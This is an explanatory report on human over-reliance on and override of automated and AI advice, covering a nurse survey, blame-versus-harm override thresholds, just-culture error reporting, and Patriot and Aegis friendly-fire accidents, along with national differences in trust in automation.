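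Permission to object may still achieve little. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that its effect depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that people do not have to argue the point each time. Hart's objection succeeded because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A hospital could instead adopt a rule that when a nurse names a specific danger in a treatment, the protocol stops until a doctor has examined the patient. Kroll and colleagues are more doubtful about appointing an official critic, citing experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues knew the dissent was a formality.

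### The survey of nurses in Timișoara

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, carried out between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for records. Only 47 of the nurses had formal training in it.

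The researchers measured override intention with eight short scenarios. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates from 1 to 5 how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and carry on with her plan. Total scores range from 8 to 40. Other questionnaires covered psychological safety, mental workload, sleep, resilience and alert fatigue, which is a dulled response caused by seeing too many alerts. The survey also measured moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it.

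Alert fatigue had the strongest association with override intention. Scores for this intention averaged 9.4 among the least fatigued nurses and 18.9 among the most fatigued. Even the higher average was below the midpoint of the scale, so these nurses were not proposing to ignore most alerts. After adjustment for the other factors, nurses who scored five points higher on alert fatigue, on a scale from 12 to 60, scored an average of 1.6 points higher on override intention. The full model explained about a third of the variation between nurses.

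Nurses who reported more psychological safety were less inclined to override alerts. Moral distress accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and the intention to override, and this indirect link was weaker where psychological safety was high (0.041, compared with 0.142 where it was low). Perhaps nurses who can complain openly about a bad alert have less need to dismiss it quietly. But Clej and colleagues surveyed the nurses only once, so they cannot tell whether a better team climate changes how nurses treat alerts or whether less exhausted nurses view both their team and the alerts more favourably.

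The researchers also make clear that what people intend to do can differ from what they do. A nurse may say she would dismiss an alert and then follow it because a supervisor is watching, or say she would follow it and then be too busy to do so. The researchers had no logs of alerts or overrides to compare with the answers. They surveyed a single hospital, and they adapted or wrote four of the questionnaires themselves.

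The survey also did not establish whether the alerts should have been followed. Dismissing a warning about a stable patient could be good judgement or neglect. Clej and colleagues grouped the nurses by their answers on fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and psychological safety, then labelled the groups "over-trusting" (26.8 percent), balanced (41.0 percent) and resistant (32.2 percent). The "over-trusting" nurses were the least tired and felt the safest to speak, but the data do not show that they trusted the software too much.

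### When it pays to follow bad advice

An operator's decision also depends on what will happen to her if she is wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the assistant's advice is wrong. Let O be the blame she would receive for overriding good advice, and F the blame for following bad advice. If she overrides, her expected blame is (1 − *p*) × O. If she follows, it is *p* × F. An operator who cares only about protecting herself will override when following would bring more blame, which means when

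*p* > O / (O + F)

Someone may be blamed much more for overriding an AI's correct advice than for following its wrong advice, because if she followed it she can say that she kept to the protocol. If the blame for overriding is nine times greater and she wants to minimise the blame she can expect, she will override the advice only when she thinks it is more than 90 percent likely to be wrong. She will therefore follow advice that she thinks is 80 percent likely to be wrong.

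Replacing blame with harm to the patient or plant in the same formula gives the safest threshold. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the operator should override whenever the chance of error exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. When that chance is between 9 and 90 percent, overriding the advice better protects the patient, but following it better protects the operator from blame.

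Staff sometimes need to be very sure that an AI is wrong before they can safely override it. When a Copenhagen dispatcher ignored a correct cardiac arrest alert, a patient could die, whereas following a false one mostly wasted an ambulance trip. If the first mistake is ten times as harmful as the second, a dispatcher should override an alert only when she is more than 91 percent sure that it is false. About 82 percent of those alerts were false, so under this assumption a dispatcher with no other information should have followed them.

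Most operators care about both blame and harm. The table shows the sum of the two, using the made-up figures above and treating one unit of blame as equal to one unit of harm.

| What the operator weighs | Cost of overriding good advice | Cost of following bad advice | Overrides when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame only | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Harm only | 1 | 10 | about 9% |
| Blame and harm | 10 | 11 | about 48% |
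| Blame and harm, with all blame cut to a tenth | 1.9 | 10.1 | about 16% |

Cutting both kinds of blame by the same proportion does not change the threshold of someone who thinks only about blame, because the ratio stays the same, but it brings the threshold of someone who also cares about the patient much closer to the safe one. An employer can therefore improve decisions without working out exactly how much blame each mistake deserves.

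This formula is a simplification. Operators seldom know the probability that advice is wrong, nobody adds up blame like this during a shift, and an error brings blame only if somebody discovers it. It also leaves out asking a colleague, which is often the best option and which CRM tries to make easier.

There is some evidence that O can be large. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, each against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had detected the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors the system's error rates weakened this effect.

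A later experiment tested whether the order of work matters. As Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with an AI system that had flagged a brain bleed. Some were told that he looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and the others that he interpreted it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7 percent found against him when he read the scan once and 52.9 percent when he read it twice, compared with 56.3 percent when no AI was involved.

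Forming an opinion before seeing the output may therefore protect the operator as well as help her catch errors. The jurors were judging short written cases, though, and AJMC (2026) notes that the results may not predict real verdicts. No one knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too, a case that would be more informative about F.

### Just culture

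A just culture is a policy of letting staff report honest mistakes without punishment while still punishing recklessness. HindSight (2023), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, considers it a mistake to call this "no-blame", as people often do, because a just culture depends on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Helmreich and colleagues likewise recommend a non-punitive approach to error but say that no organisation can survive if it lets employees disregard procedures.

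The line is hard to draw in practice. Of the errors that Helmreich and colleagues' observers recorded in cockpits, 54 percent were deliberate departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory. Only 2 percent of these led to a further error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, compared with 69 percent of errors caused by a lack of knowledge or skill. An airline that punished every deliberate departure would punish much of normal flying, and its pilots would soon stop reporting such departures. Helmreich and colleagues suggest that frequent departures may mean the procedures are unsuitable, too complex or too numerous.

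A plant may require engineers to open the reports an AI assistant cites before they sign a work order. An engineer who deliberately skips this check has broken the rule, and her manager has reason to discipline her if she is the only one doing it. If the whole team skips it because the schedule leaves no time to read the reports, disciplining her will not fix the schedule.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises advice from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, on who should judge such cases. The process should be separate from performance reviews, explain its reasoning and allow appeals. The panel should include people from across the organisation, some of whom know the work. The organisation should also decide who chooses the panel, so that managers do not simply appoint it. If the case involves an AI assistant, at least one panel member should be someone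 who uses it on shift, because a reviewer who has only seen a demonstration may not realise how plausible its wrong answers look.

### How a report becomes a correction

Protection from punishment only matters if somebody acts on the reports. In the Aviation Safety Action Programs run by airlines in the United States, a pilot who has made or seen an error files a report, and for many types of incident the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees not to take action against her. A team with members from the airline's management, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews the report, draws up a plan to prevent a repeat and tells the pilot what it decided. When Helmreich and colleagues wrote, American Airlines was receiving more than 3,500 reports a year.

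Replying to pilots who report safety concerns is an important part of the process. At one airline surveyed, 68 percent of pilots believed that management would act on their safety suggestions. At another, 19 percent did, although 57 percent knew where to send them. Dobbe names lack of follow-up as a common reason people do not use reporting systems, along with a confusing interface and the fear that someone will use the information against them or a colleague.

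Reports still give an incomplete picture. Liston and colleagues reviewed ten randomly chosen patient records from a two-week period and found 16 adverse events. Staff across the whole unit reported 11 that month. The counts cover different patients and partly different kinds of event, so they do not give a reporting rate, but the gap is hard to explain unless many events went unreported. The unit also scored 20 percent below average on how often staff report mistakes caught before they reach the patient, a category that would include an AI error that a nurse notices and corrects.

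Airlines partly fill the gaps in error reporting by observing normal flights. Helmreich and colleagues trained observers, including pilots from the union, and promised crews that nobody would pass their names to management or the regulator. The observers found that crews in one fleet often left checklists unfinished or didn't use them at all. Neither the airline's own checks nor government inspections had suggested this. A nuclear plant could adapt the method by having a trusted colleague sit with engineers for a few days and count how often they open the records that an AI assistant cites.

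### Why AI errors are harder to report

Aviation's reporting systems work best when investigators can reconstruct what happened. If a pilot reports a faulty altimeter, a technician can bench-test it. A language model may give a different answer to the same question, because many models generate text partly at random and suppliers update the model and the documents it searches. Suppose an engineer reports that an assistant gave hardened grease as the only cause of a sticking valve. If a reviewer asks the same question a week later and the answer also lists a bent stem, he may conclude that she misread the first answer.

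A report of an AI error is much more useful if the software has saved the exact question, the answer, the passages it retrieved, the model version and the time. An operator in the middle of a task will not copy all this down, so the deploying organisation has to set up automatic logging before it introduces the assistant.

An assistant's error can also look like the operator's own. When an engineer writes a work order based on an assistant's answer, the order carries her name. If the reporting form offers only human error or equipment failure, she will probably tick human error, since the software ran normally. A form could ask separately whether an assistant's output contributed and what would have revealed the mistake. Even then, she may never learn that the assistant left out a relevant event, so some omissions will be found only when someone compares its answers with the full records.

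Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends medicines that should not be taken together, and the nurse takes the blame for failing to notice. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to identify the woman. Dobbe recounts that US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and "inadequate safety culture" as contributing factors.

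Finding the cause of an AI error may require the supplier's help. At Duke, the developers of Sepsis Watch worked alongside its users and changed its training and documentation after nurses told them what was going wrong. A hospital that buys its software can usually see that an answer was wrong, but it may not be able to tell whether the fault came from the model, the search, the patient's record or the local setup. It also cannot see whether other customers have had the same problem.

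That last point makes shared reporting more valuable for AI than for most errors by one person. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) argues that those who govern AI should learn from air crash investigators, and points out that a bias in a widely used diagnostic system could affect many patients. Twenty hospitals that pooled their reports would see a pattern where one hospital may see only a single odd result. In the nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could add NIVA's errors to the plant events it already collects.

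Aviation specialists are still working out how far their approach applies to AI. In *Just Culture and artificial intelligence*, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) ask whether organisations need to expand their just-culture rules for AI. In 2025, judges, prosecutors and aviation staff discussed automation and justice at a conference in Ljubljana. EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025) reports that they thought it was difficult for law and regulation to keep up with the technology.

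### Managers and suppliers

Critics can fairly object that no-blame reporting may protect the wrong people. Ireland's health service, the HSE, says just culture emphasises that mistakes generally come from faulty organisational cultures, not from the individuals directly involved. That is often true, and it is fairer to nurses, but a manager could use the same reasoning to excuse his own decisions. If he bought an assistant without testing it, cut the time for checking and ignored two complaints, he could call the resulting accident a system failure. Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes misread system safety as a way to shift accountability from humans to the system, but he thinks system safety has led to better ways of holding individuals responsible.

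The objection is strongest against a policy that only promises not to punish. A just culture should protect a nurse who reports that she followed a bad alert, but it gives no reason to protect a manager who read her report and left the alert unchanged. To distinguish the two cases, a hospital can record who received each report, what they decided and their deadline for acting. It also helps if people outside management see the reports. On the American airline teams, union and regulator representatives see the same reports as management, so a manager would find it harder to suppress one that embarrassed him.

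Frontline reports will not expose every bad decision higher up. Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences in a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, which was involved in two fatal crashes. Pilots cannot report a weakness in a system nobody has explained to them. Finding that kind of failure requires an audit of what managers and the manufacturer knew.

Suppliers have a weaker claim to protection than staff. A nurse may lose her job for admitting a mistake, whereas a software company risks some revenue and reputation, and it often knows far more about the fault. Kroll and colleagues accuse AI providers of disclaiming responsibility for downstream harm and using the human in the loop to shift liability onto users. Whatever the law requires, a hospital can resist this by insisting in the contract that the supplier keep records of each answer, investigate reported errors within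 a fixed time and disclose faults that other customers have found.

An employer's promise does not bind a prosecutor or a jury. Participants at the Ljubljana conference heard that prosecutors and courts often have little freedom in how they apply existing law. An operator who reports an AI error in good faith could therefore face a lawsuit over it, even if her employer thanks her for the report. A hospital that asks nurses to report errors should tell them this in advance and say whether it will pay for their defence.

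## How training and doctrine shape the use of the same technology

Most of the norms described so far are unwritten, but armed forces write many of theirs down. Their doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, sets out which decisions a machine may take, and their training determines what a crew does when there is no time to think. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two US services that run very similar missile defences in different ways: the Army with Patriot and the Navy with Aegis. Both systems are decades old and neither is a modern AI assistant, so the comparison is evidence about organisations, and only indirectly about how people will treat a language model.

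### Two systems that do much the same job

Patriot defends places on land, and Aegis defends warships. Both use radar to detect aircraft and missiles, and each detected object becomes a "track" on a screen. Before any decision about firing, the crew or the software labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown. They base the label on evidence that includes the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that asks aircraft to identify themselves.

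Both systems let the crew choose how much of this work to automate. In the most manual setting, a person identifies every track. In a more automated setting, the software identifies tracks and picks out threats, but a person decides whether to fire. In the most automated setting, the software fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it.

### What each service settled in advance

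In its official 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. Critics later said Patriot training relied on "rote drills" and neglected judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

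Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that identified training as a further cause of the friendly fire. For 12 years, the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Operators who always practise on one kind of target get little practice at recognising others.

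The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at any contact that did not reply.

The same passage ends less cautiously, with an instruction that the crew must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A sailor who followed the manual would therefore doubt the equipment when she had time to check, but otherwise she would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter as hostile.

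| What the service settled | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual division of work | The system engages automatically unless a person stops it | Several sailors help to identify each track |
| Emphasis in training | Fast drills, mostly against ballistic missiles | Continuous training, with responsibility placed on the crew |
| What operators should doubt | Very little, in practice | The IFF equipment |
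| What to do when time is short | Let the system engage | Treat a contact that gives no correct reply as an enemy |

Certification is the formal confirmation that a crew or ship can do its job. Kahn and colleagues include it among the organisational choices that can build in automation bias, but they do not compare the two services' certification in any detail.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The deadliest accident that Kahn and colleagues describe happened in 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, when the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They believed an F-14 fighter was attacking their ship (American Homefront Project, 2025).

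The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The crew's mistake was closer to under-reliance than to automation bias, because they acted against correct information on their own screens.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people whom the Navy has taught to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. That is plausible, but their evidence that the Navy taught this scepticism is weaker than it looks. The manual containing the instruction to doubt IFF dates from three years after the shoot-down, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues also do not trace what the Navy changed after the accident, so the instruction may predate the accident or be a response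 to it. It would be an odd response, since the Vincennes crew erred by disbelieving equipment that worked.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues also count a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt, and the incident is weaker evidence of how Patriot crews used the system.

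The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements and called it unacceptable. The figure is based on very few events. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, according to MIT Technology Review. Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements would make 18 percent. The rate also excludes friendly aircraft that crews correctly did not fire on.

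The Board criticised the Army for an operating protocol that was "largely automatic", and thought the troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. SpaceNews reports that the Board also found technical causes, as the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and Patriot crews could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the Board, which was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it.

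In some of the incidents that Kahn and colleagues describe, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, which required a person to decide whether to fire. The operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, so the required human decision did not catch the error. A supervisor who signs a work order because an AI assistant's answer reads well is in much the same position.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

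On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

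The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later, with many of its conclusions blacked out. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists the contributing factors as too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with its strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for stepping in firmly when a colleague, even a senior one, is about to make a mistake. Airlines teach crews to challenge each other in much the same way in crew resource management.

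TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent faults, in the weeks before the launch, in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on duty that night did not know that the IFF was not working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems.

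Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts what followed. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and somebody labelled the two jets "unknown". The strike group's staff first saw a sign of serious trouble when their lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

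Investigators called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that these people failed to give backup "as expected, trained on, and certified".

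The crews had practised little together. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with its strike group. One official in the group told investigators that he would have liked joint exercises longer than two days. The crews ticked off each item and moved on, with no time to discover that something did not work and try another way. Such exercises can meet certification requirements without showing how two crews will work together when their equipment fails.

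Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also faulted the crews for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues, writing a month before the shoot-down, associated this bias with the Army. If the Navy still had a norm of doubting its IFF, that norm had little effect on this watch.

Doubt would have been reasonable because, as retired Navy captain Bradley Martin says in TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, systems like Aegis occasionally misreport objects or show one object as two. But a general warning that equipment can fail is much less useful than a note at the start of a shift that the IFF is broken.

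Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to add up the risks from poor equipment and inexperienced crews, and that doing so would have "inspired a questioning attitude". The Navy has not published whom it disciplined. The downed jet's crew shared their accounts with squadron mates, and a third party posted them on social media. Investigators found that the airmen were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat. People in hospitals and airlines lose trust in reporting systems for the same reason.

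### Whether culture made the difference

Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation's rules and training can build in automation bias, and that neither the Army's nor the Navy's approach is fail-safe. They do not go as far as attributing the accidents to an Army culture of trusting machines and a Navy culture of doubting them.

The services were also doing different jobs. The threat of ballistic missiles shaped the Army's guidance, and a crew that waits to be certain about a missile may be killed before it responds, so the Army would have had reason to choose automatic engagement whatever its general attitude to machines. The Navy could assign several qualified sailors to one track partly because a cruiser has a large crew. In 2003, a Patriot operator who doubted her system would have had little else to check it against, because her battery could not use what other sensors had detected.

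Neither service has a demonstrably better record. The Vincennes crew killed far more people than the Patriot crews did, but they shot down an airliner, which can hold hundreds of passengers, while the Patriot crews shot down fighters, which hold one or two people. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each service's crews tracked without firing, and under what pressure. Kahn and colleagues do not provide these numbers. With only two organisations and a handful of accidents over 36 years, almost any difference between the services could explain the outcomes.

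Comparing crews within one service would be more informative, and the Red Sea campaign nearly allows this. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Most of those ships did not shoot down a friendly jet, so the fault alone cannot explain the accident. Other possible factors include the Gettysburg crew's habits, the ship's short time with the strike group, and the bad luck of jets returning during an attack. The Navy has not published how the other crews trained. Investigators tend to find gaps in training after an accident because they look for them, and they might find similar gaps on ships with clean records.

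Better evidence that training has an effect comes from the Patriot operators who confirmed a wrong identification, and from the Army's own account of skills lost over 12 years. Both are consistent with the experiments on automation bias. Together they make it likely that default settings and drills change how a crew uses a machine, but they do not show how much an organisation should automate.

### Software that changes after the crew is certified

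The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. Each software correction also changes a system that crews have already learned to use.

Weapons software usually changes slowly. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the Army's user test of one new version of Patriot's software ran from May 2012 to January 2013. A software company can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight, and the organisation using it may learn of the change from a release note. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar case with cars. When Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its Autosteer function, it sent new alerts and controls over the air. Drivers could read a summary, but Tesla required no training.

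Boeing based its hazard ratings for the 737 MAX's new flight-control software on assumptions about how pilots would respond if it activated in error. US accident investigators later examined two crashes and a near-crash, and found that the pilots in all three had responded differently than Boeing assumed.

An update that improves an assistant can leave its users worse at catching its errors. Suppose engineers have learned that their assistant overlooks older event reports, so they always search for those reports themselves. The supplier fixes this, but the new version sometimes confuses two similar valve models, and the engineers keep checking for the old fault. In the earlier made-up example, frequent checks left about six of the better assistant's 20 errors uncaught. If an update cuts the errors to 15 but also halves the share that a check finds, from 80 to 40 percent, about ten go uncaught.

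Kahn and colleagues recommend requalifying users when changes to a system call for it, and regularly reviewing the policies that govern its use. Recertifying everyone after every small update would be expensive, and staff would soon treat it as a formality. A plant could recertify staff only when an update lets the assistant do something new. For other updates, it could require in its contract that each one wait until its own staff have tested the new version on a fixed set of questions, including some that the old version got wrong. The testers can then tell each shift which errors are gone and which are new.

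Operators also need to know about faults that arise between updates. An assistant whose document search stopped adding new reports last week may still answer as fluently as before, and an engineer is as unlikely to notice the fault as the Gettysburg's watch was to guess that its IFF was down. A notice on the screen would tell her, provided the organisation has made somebody responsible for posting it.

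## National and professional differences in the use of automation

The US Army and Navy trained their crews to use similar missile defences in different ways. Companies now sell the same AI assistant to airlines, hospitals and power plants in many countries, where staff may have different ideas about when to contradict a superior or depart from a procedure. An assistant that is safe in one country could therefore be less safe in another. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots and older automation, and much of it concerns what people say rather than what they do.

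### Hofstede's dimensions

Researchers who compare countries often use a scheme from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. He analysed questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around 1970 and scored each country on four dimensions. He later added more dimensions.

Power distance is how far people accept unequal authority. On a flight deck, it shows in how often subordinates are afraid to disagree, according to *Intercultural and Plane Crashes*. Uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable people are with unpredictable situations, and how much they want rules to prevent them. The other two original dimensions are individualism, which is how far people put their own interests before their group's, and masculinity, Hofstede's name for valuing competition over cooperation.

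These definitions suggest how people might treat automation. Where power distance is high, a junior engineer may be slow to question an assistant that her manager has endorsed. The predictions from uncertainty avoidance are less clear. *An Empirical Model of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, gives the example of an operator who works manually to avoid even a slight chance of an automation error. But someone else who dislikes uncertainty might prefer the automation because it applies the same rule every time.

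Chien and colleagues also point out that an operator may work manually because he is confident he can do better than the system. He behaves the same way as the cautious operator but needs different help. Evidence that the system is reliable might reassure the cautious operator, while the confident one may need to see his own error rate.

### What pilots in 12 countries said

In 1997 Paul Sherman, Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt published a survey of 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations, which included 11 items about automation. Agreement with these items varied about four times as much across nations as across airlines within a nation, and about six times as much across nations as between pilots of standard and automated aircraft.

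By these ratios, if agreement with a statement differed by up to 40 percentage points between countries, it would differ by about 10 points between airlines in the same country and by about 7 points between pilots of the two kinds of aircraft. Experience of automated aircraft matters less than one might have expected.

Nationality was a good guide to a pilot's answers in the survey, but this does not show that national culture was the reason. Countries also differ in their flight schools, regulators, aircraft and languages, and any of these could affect what pilots think of automation or how they fill in a questionnaire.

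Merritt later tested whether Hofstede's dimensions apply to pilots, since training might have erased the differences he found among office workers. Her study, published in 2000, used answers from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. Her country scores correlated strongly with Hofstede's for power distance (0.87) and less strongly for uncertainty avoidance (0.68), where 1 would be a perfect match. She got these results with questions chosen to suit pilots, as Hofstede's own worked less well. Pilots therefore seem to keep some of their national outlook, though how much a survey finds depends on the questions used.

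UT News' *UT professor studies influence of cultural factors in complex fields* (1999) quotes Helmreich as saying that such differences were not disappearing, though he had thought they might be. By then, his group had surveyed nearly 20,000 pilots in more than 20 countries.

### Whether attitudes predict conduct

The main objection came in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a review that Boeing commissioned. In it, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins and two colleagues, one of them an AeroMexico captain, argued that attitudes are not behaviour and that nobody had proved that national culture affects how crews conduct a flight (Hutchins, Holder and Pérez, 2002).

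In *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, Mumaw and Holder (2002) call the usual approach "essentialism", the view that a person acquires a culture early in life and that it then shows in everything she does. They contrast this with a "contextualist" view, which looks at how people use the resources around them to decide what to do. For example, a first officer might question the autopilot's descent when the checklist tells her to read out the altitude, but stay silent on the same descent when it does not. A contextualist would examine the checklist before considering her upbringing as an explanation.

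The objection is especially strong for automation. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment shut down an engine after saying that they would not. If pilots can be wrong about their own behaviour, two countries' pilots may differ more in the cockpit than in their answers, or not differ there at all.

However, national culture may still have an effect, since Hutchins and colleagues showed only that the case for one was unproven. A better test would be to survey crews and then watch the same crews fly. *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* used this design to study the culture of airlines. Researchers could do the same in several countries, with crews flying similar aircraft under similar procedures, and record how often each crew cross-checks the automation.

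Accidents are a poor substitute for such a study. *Intercultural and Plane Crashes* notes that people have blamed national culture for the crash of Avianca Flight 52, whose pilots did not make clear to air traffic control how little fuel they had. But the controllers also failed to ask whether the crew were declaring an emergency. An investigator who looks only at the crew's culture could miss the controllers' part.

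### From a national average to one crew

Even if national differences in conduct are real, a country's average is a poor guide to how an individual operator will behave. Hofstede warned against using country scores to describe individuals because people within a country vary so much.

Suppose that people in country A are more deferential on average than people in country B, by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ). If deference follows a bell curve in both countries, a randomly chosen person from A will be more deferential than a randomly chosen person from B about 64 percent of the time. A manager who guessed from nationality which of two operators, one from each country, was more likely to challenge the assistant would be wrong about 36 percent of the time. If the averages were a full standard deviation apart, which is a large difference, the manager would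 still be wrong about 24 percent of the time.

In 2010, Air India Express Flight 812 crashed after an unstable approach, killing 158 of the 166 people aboard. *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) reports that the captain was British and the first officer Indian. Investigators concluded that the captain had ignored the first officer's "submissive concern", and thought social and cultural factors had played a role. India scores well above Britain on Hofstede's measure of power distance, which fits the first officer's reluctance to insist. The scores would also have predicted a captain who welcomed disagreement, but investigators described this one as authoritative.

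National scores are even less useful to an airline with a mixed workforce. The chief pilot of Avion Express told Pierobon that the airline's pilots were of around 50 nationalities. A captain and first officer could therefore be paired in about 2,500 combinations of nationality, far too many to have a separate way of working for each.

Nathan Johnston, who manages human factors training at Air New Zealand, says that few events at his airline have a multicultural element and most of those have other important causes, such as poor workload management. This is one manager's judgement, and staff may be reluctant to report a colleague's nationality. But his experience supports the advice of another instructor in Pierobon's article, Antonio De Marchi, who recommends training observable behaviour instead of teaching crews about cultures. For example, an airline could require the first officer to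 state her own choice of diversion airport before anyone opens the AI assistant's recommendation, and an instructor could see whether she does so, whatever her nationality.

### Experiments on trust in automation

Experiments can avoid some of the problems with surveys by giving people in different countries the same task. Chien and colleagues planned such a comparison and first built a questionnaire to measure trust in automation, without yet comparing countries. They tested 110 statements from eight earlier questionnaires on 65 paid volunteers and kept 42 of the statements. These covered how well people expect the automation to perform, whether they understand how it works, and whether they believe its designers meant well.

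In 2018, the group published a comparison of participants in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Participants looked for targets using an automated aid, while the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the participants' workload. Changing reliability and workload had broadly similar effects in all three countries. The countries differed in how much participants initially trusted the aid, and somewhat in how strongly the changes affected them.

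If this holds for AI assistants, people in different countries may start with different levels of trust but respond to the assistant's performance in much the same way. The first weeks of a deployment would then need the most attention, because staff would have seen little of the assistant's performance. This is a guess based on a laboratory target-detection task, in which participants faced no pressure from superiors and no patients were at risk.

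### Language and the assistant's manner

Language models express certainty in ordinary sentences, which creates a problem that older aids did not have. A model is overconfident when its wording suggests more certainty than its accuracy justifies. Earlier research had studied this only in English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the question to other languages and finds that people over-rely on these models in more than one language.

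The study also explains why a direct translation can mislead. English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions of certainty, such as "I'm pretty sure", while Japanese speakers routinely use weaker ones, closer to "I think" or "maybe". An English-speaking engineer might therefore take "maybe" as a reason to open the cited reports, but a Japanese engineer might read its equivalent as ordinary politeness and act on the answer. Models may also sound more confident in some languages than in others.

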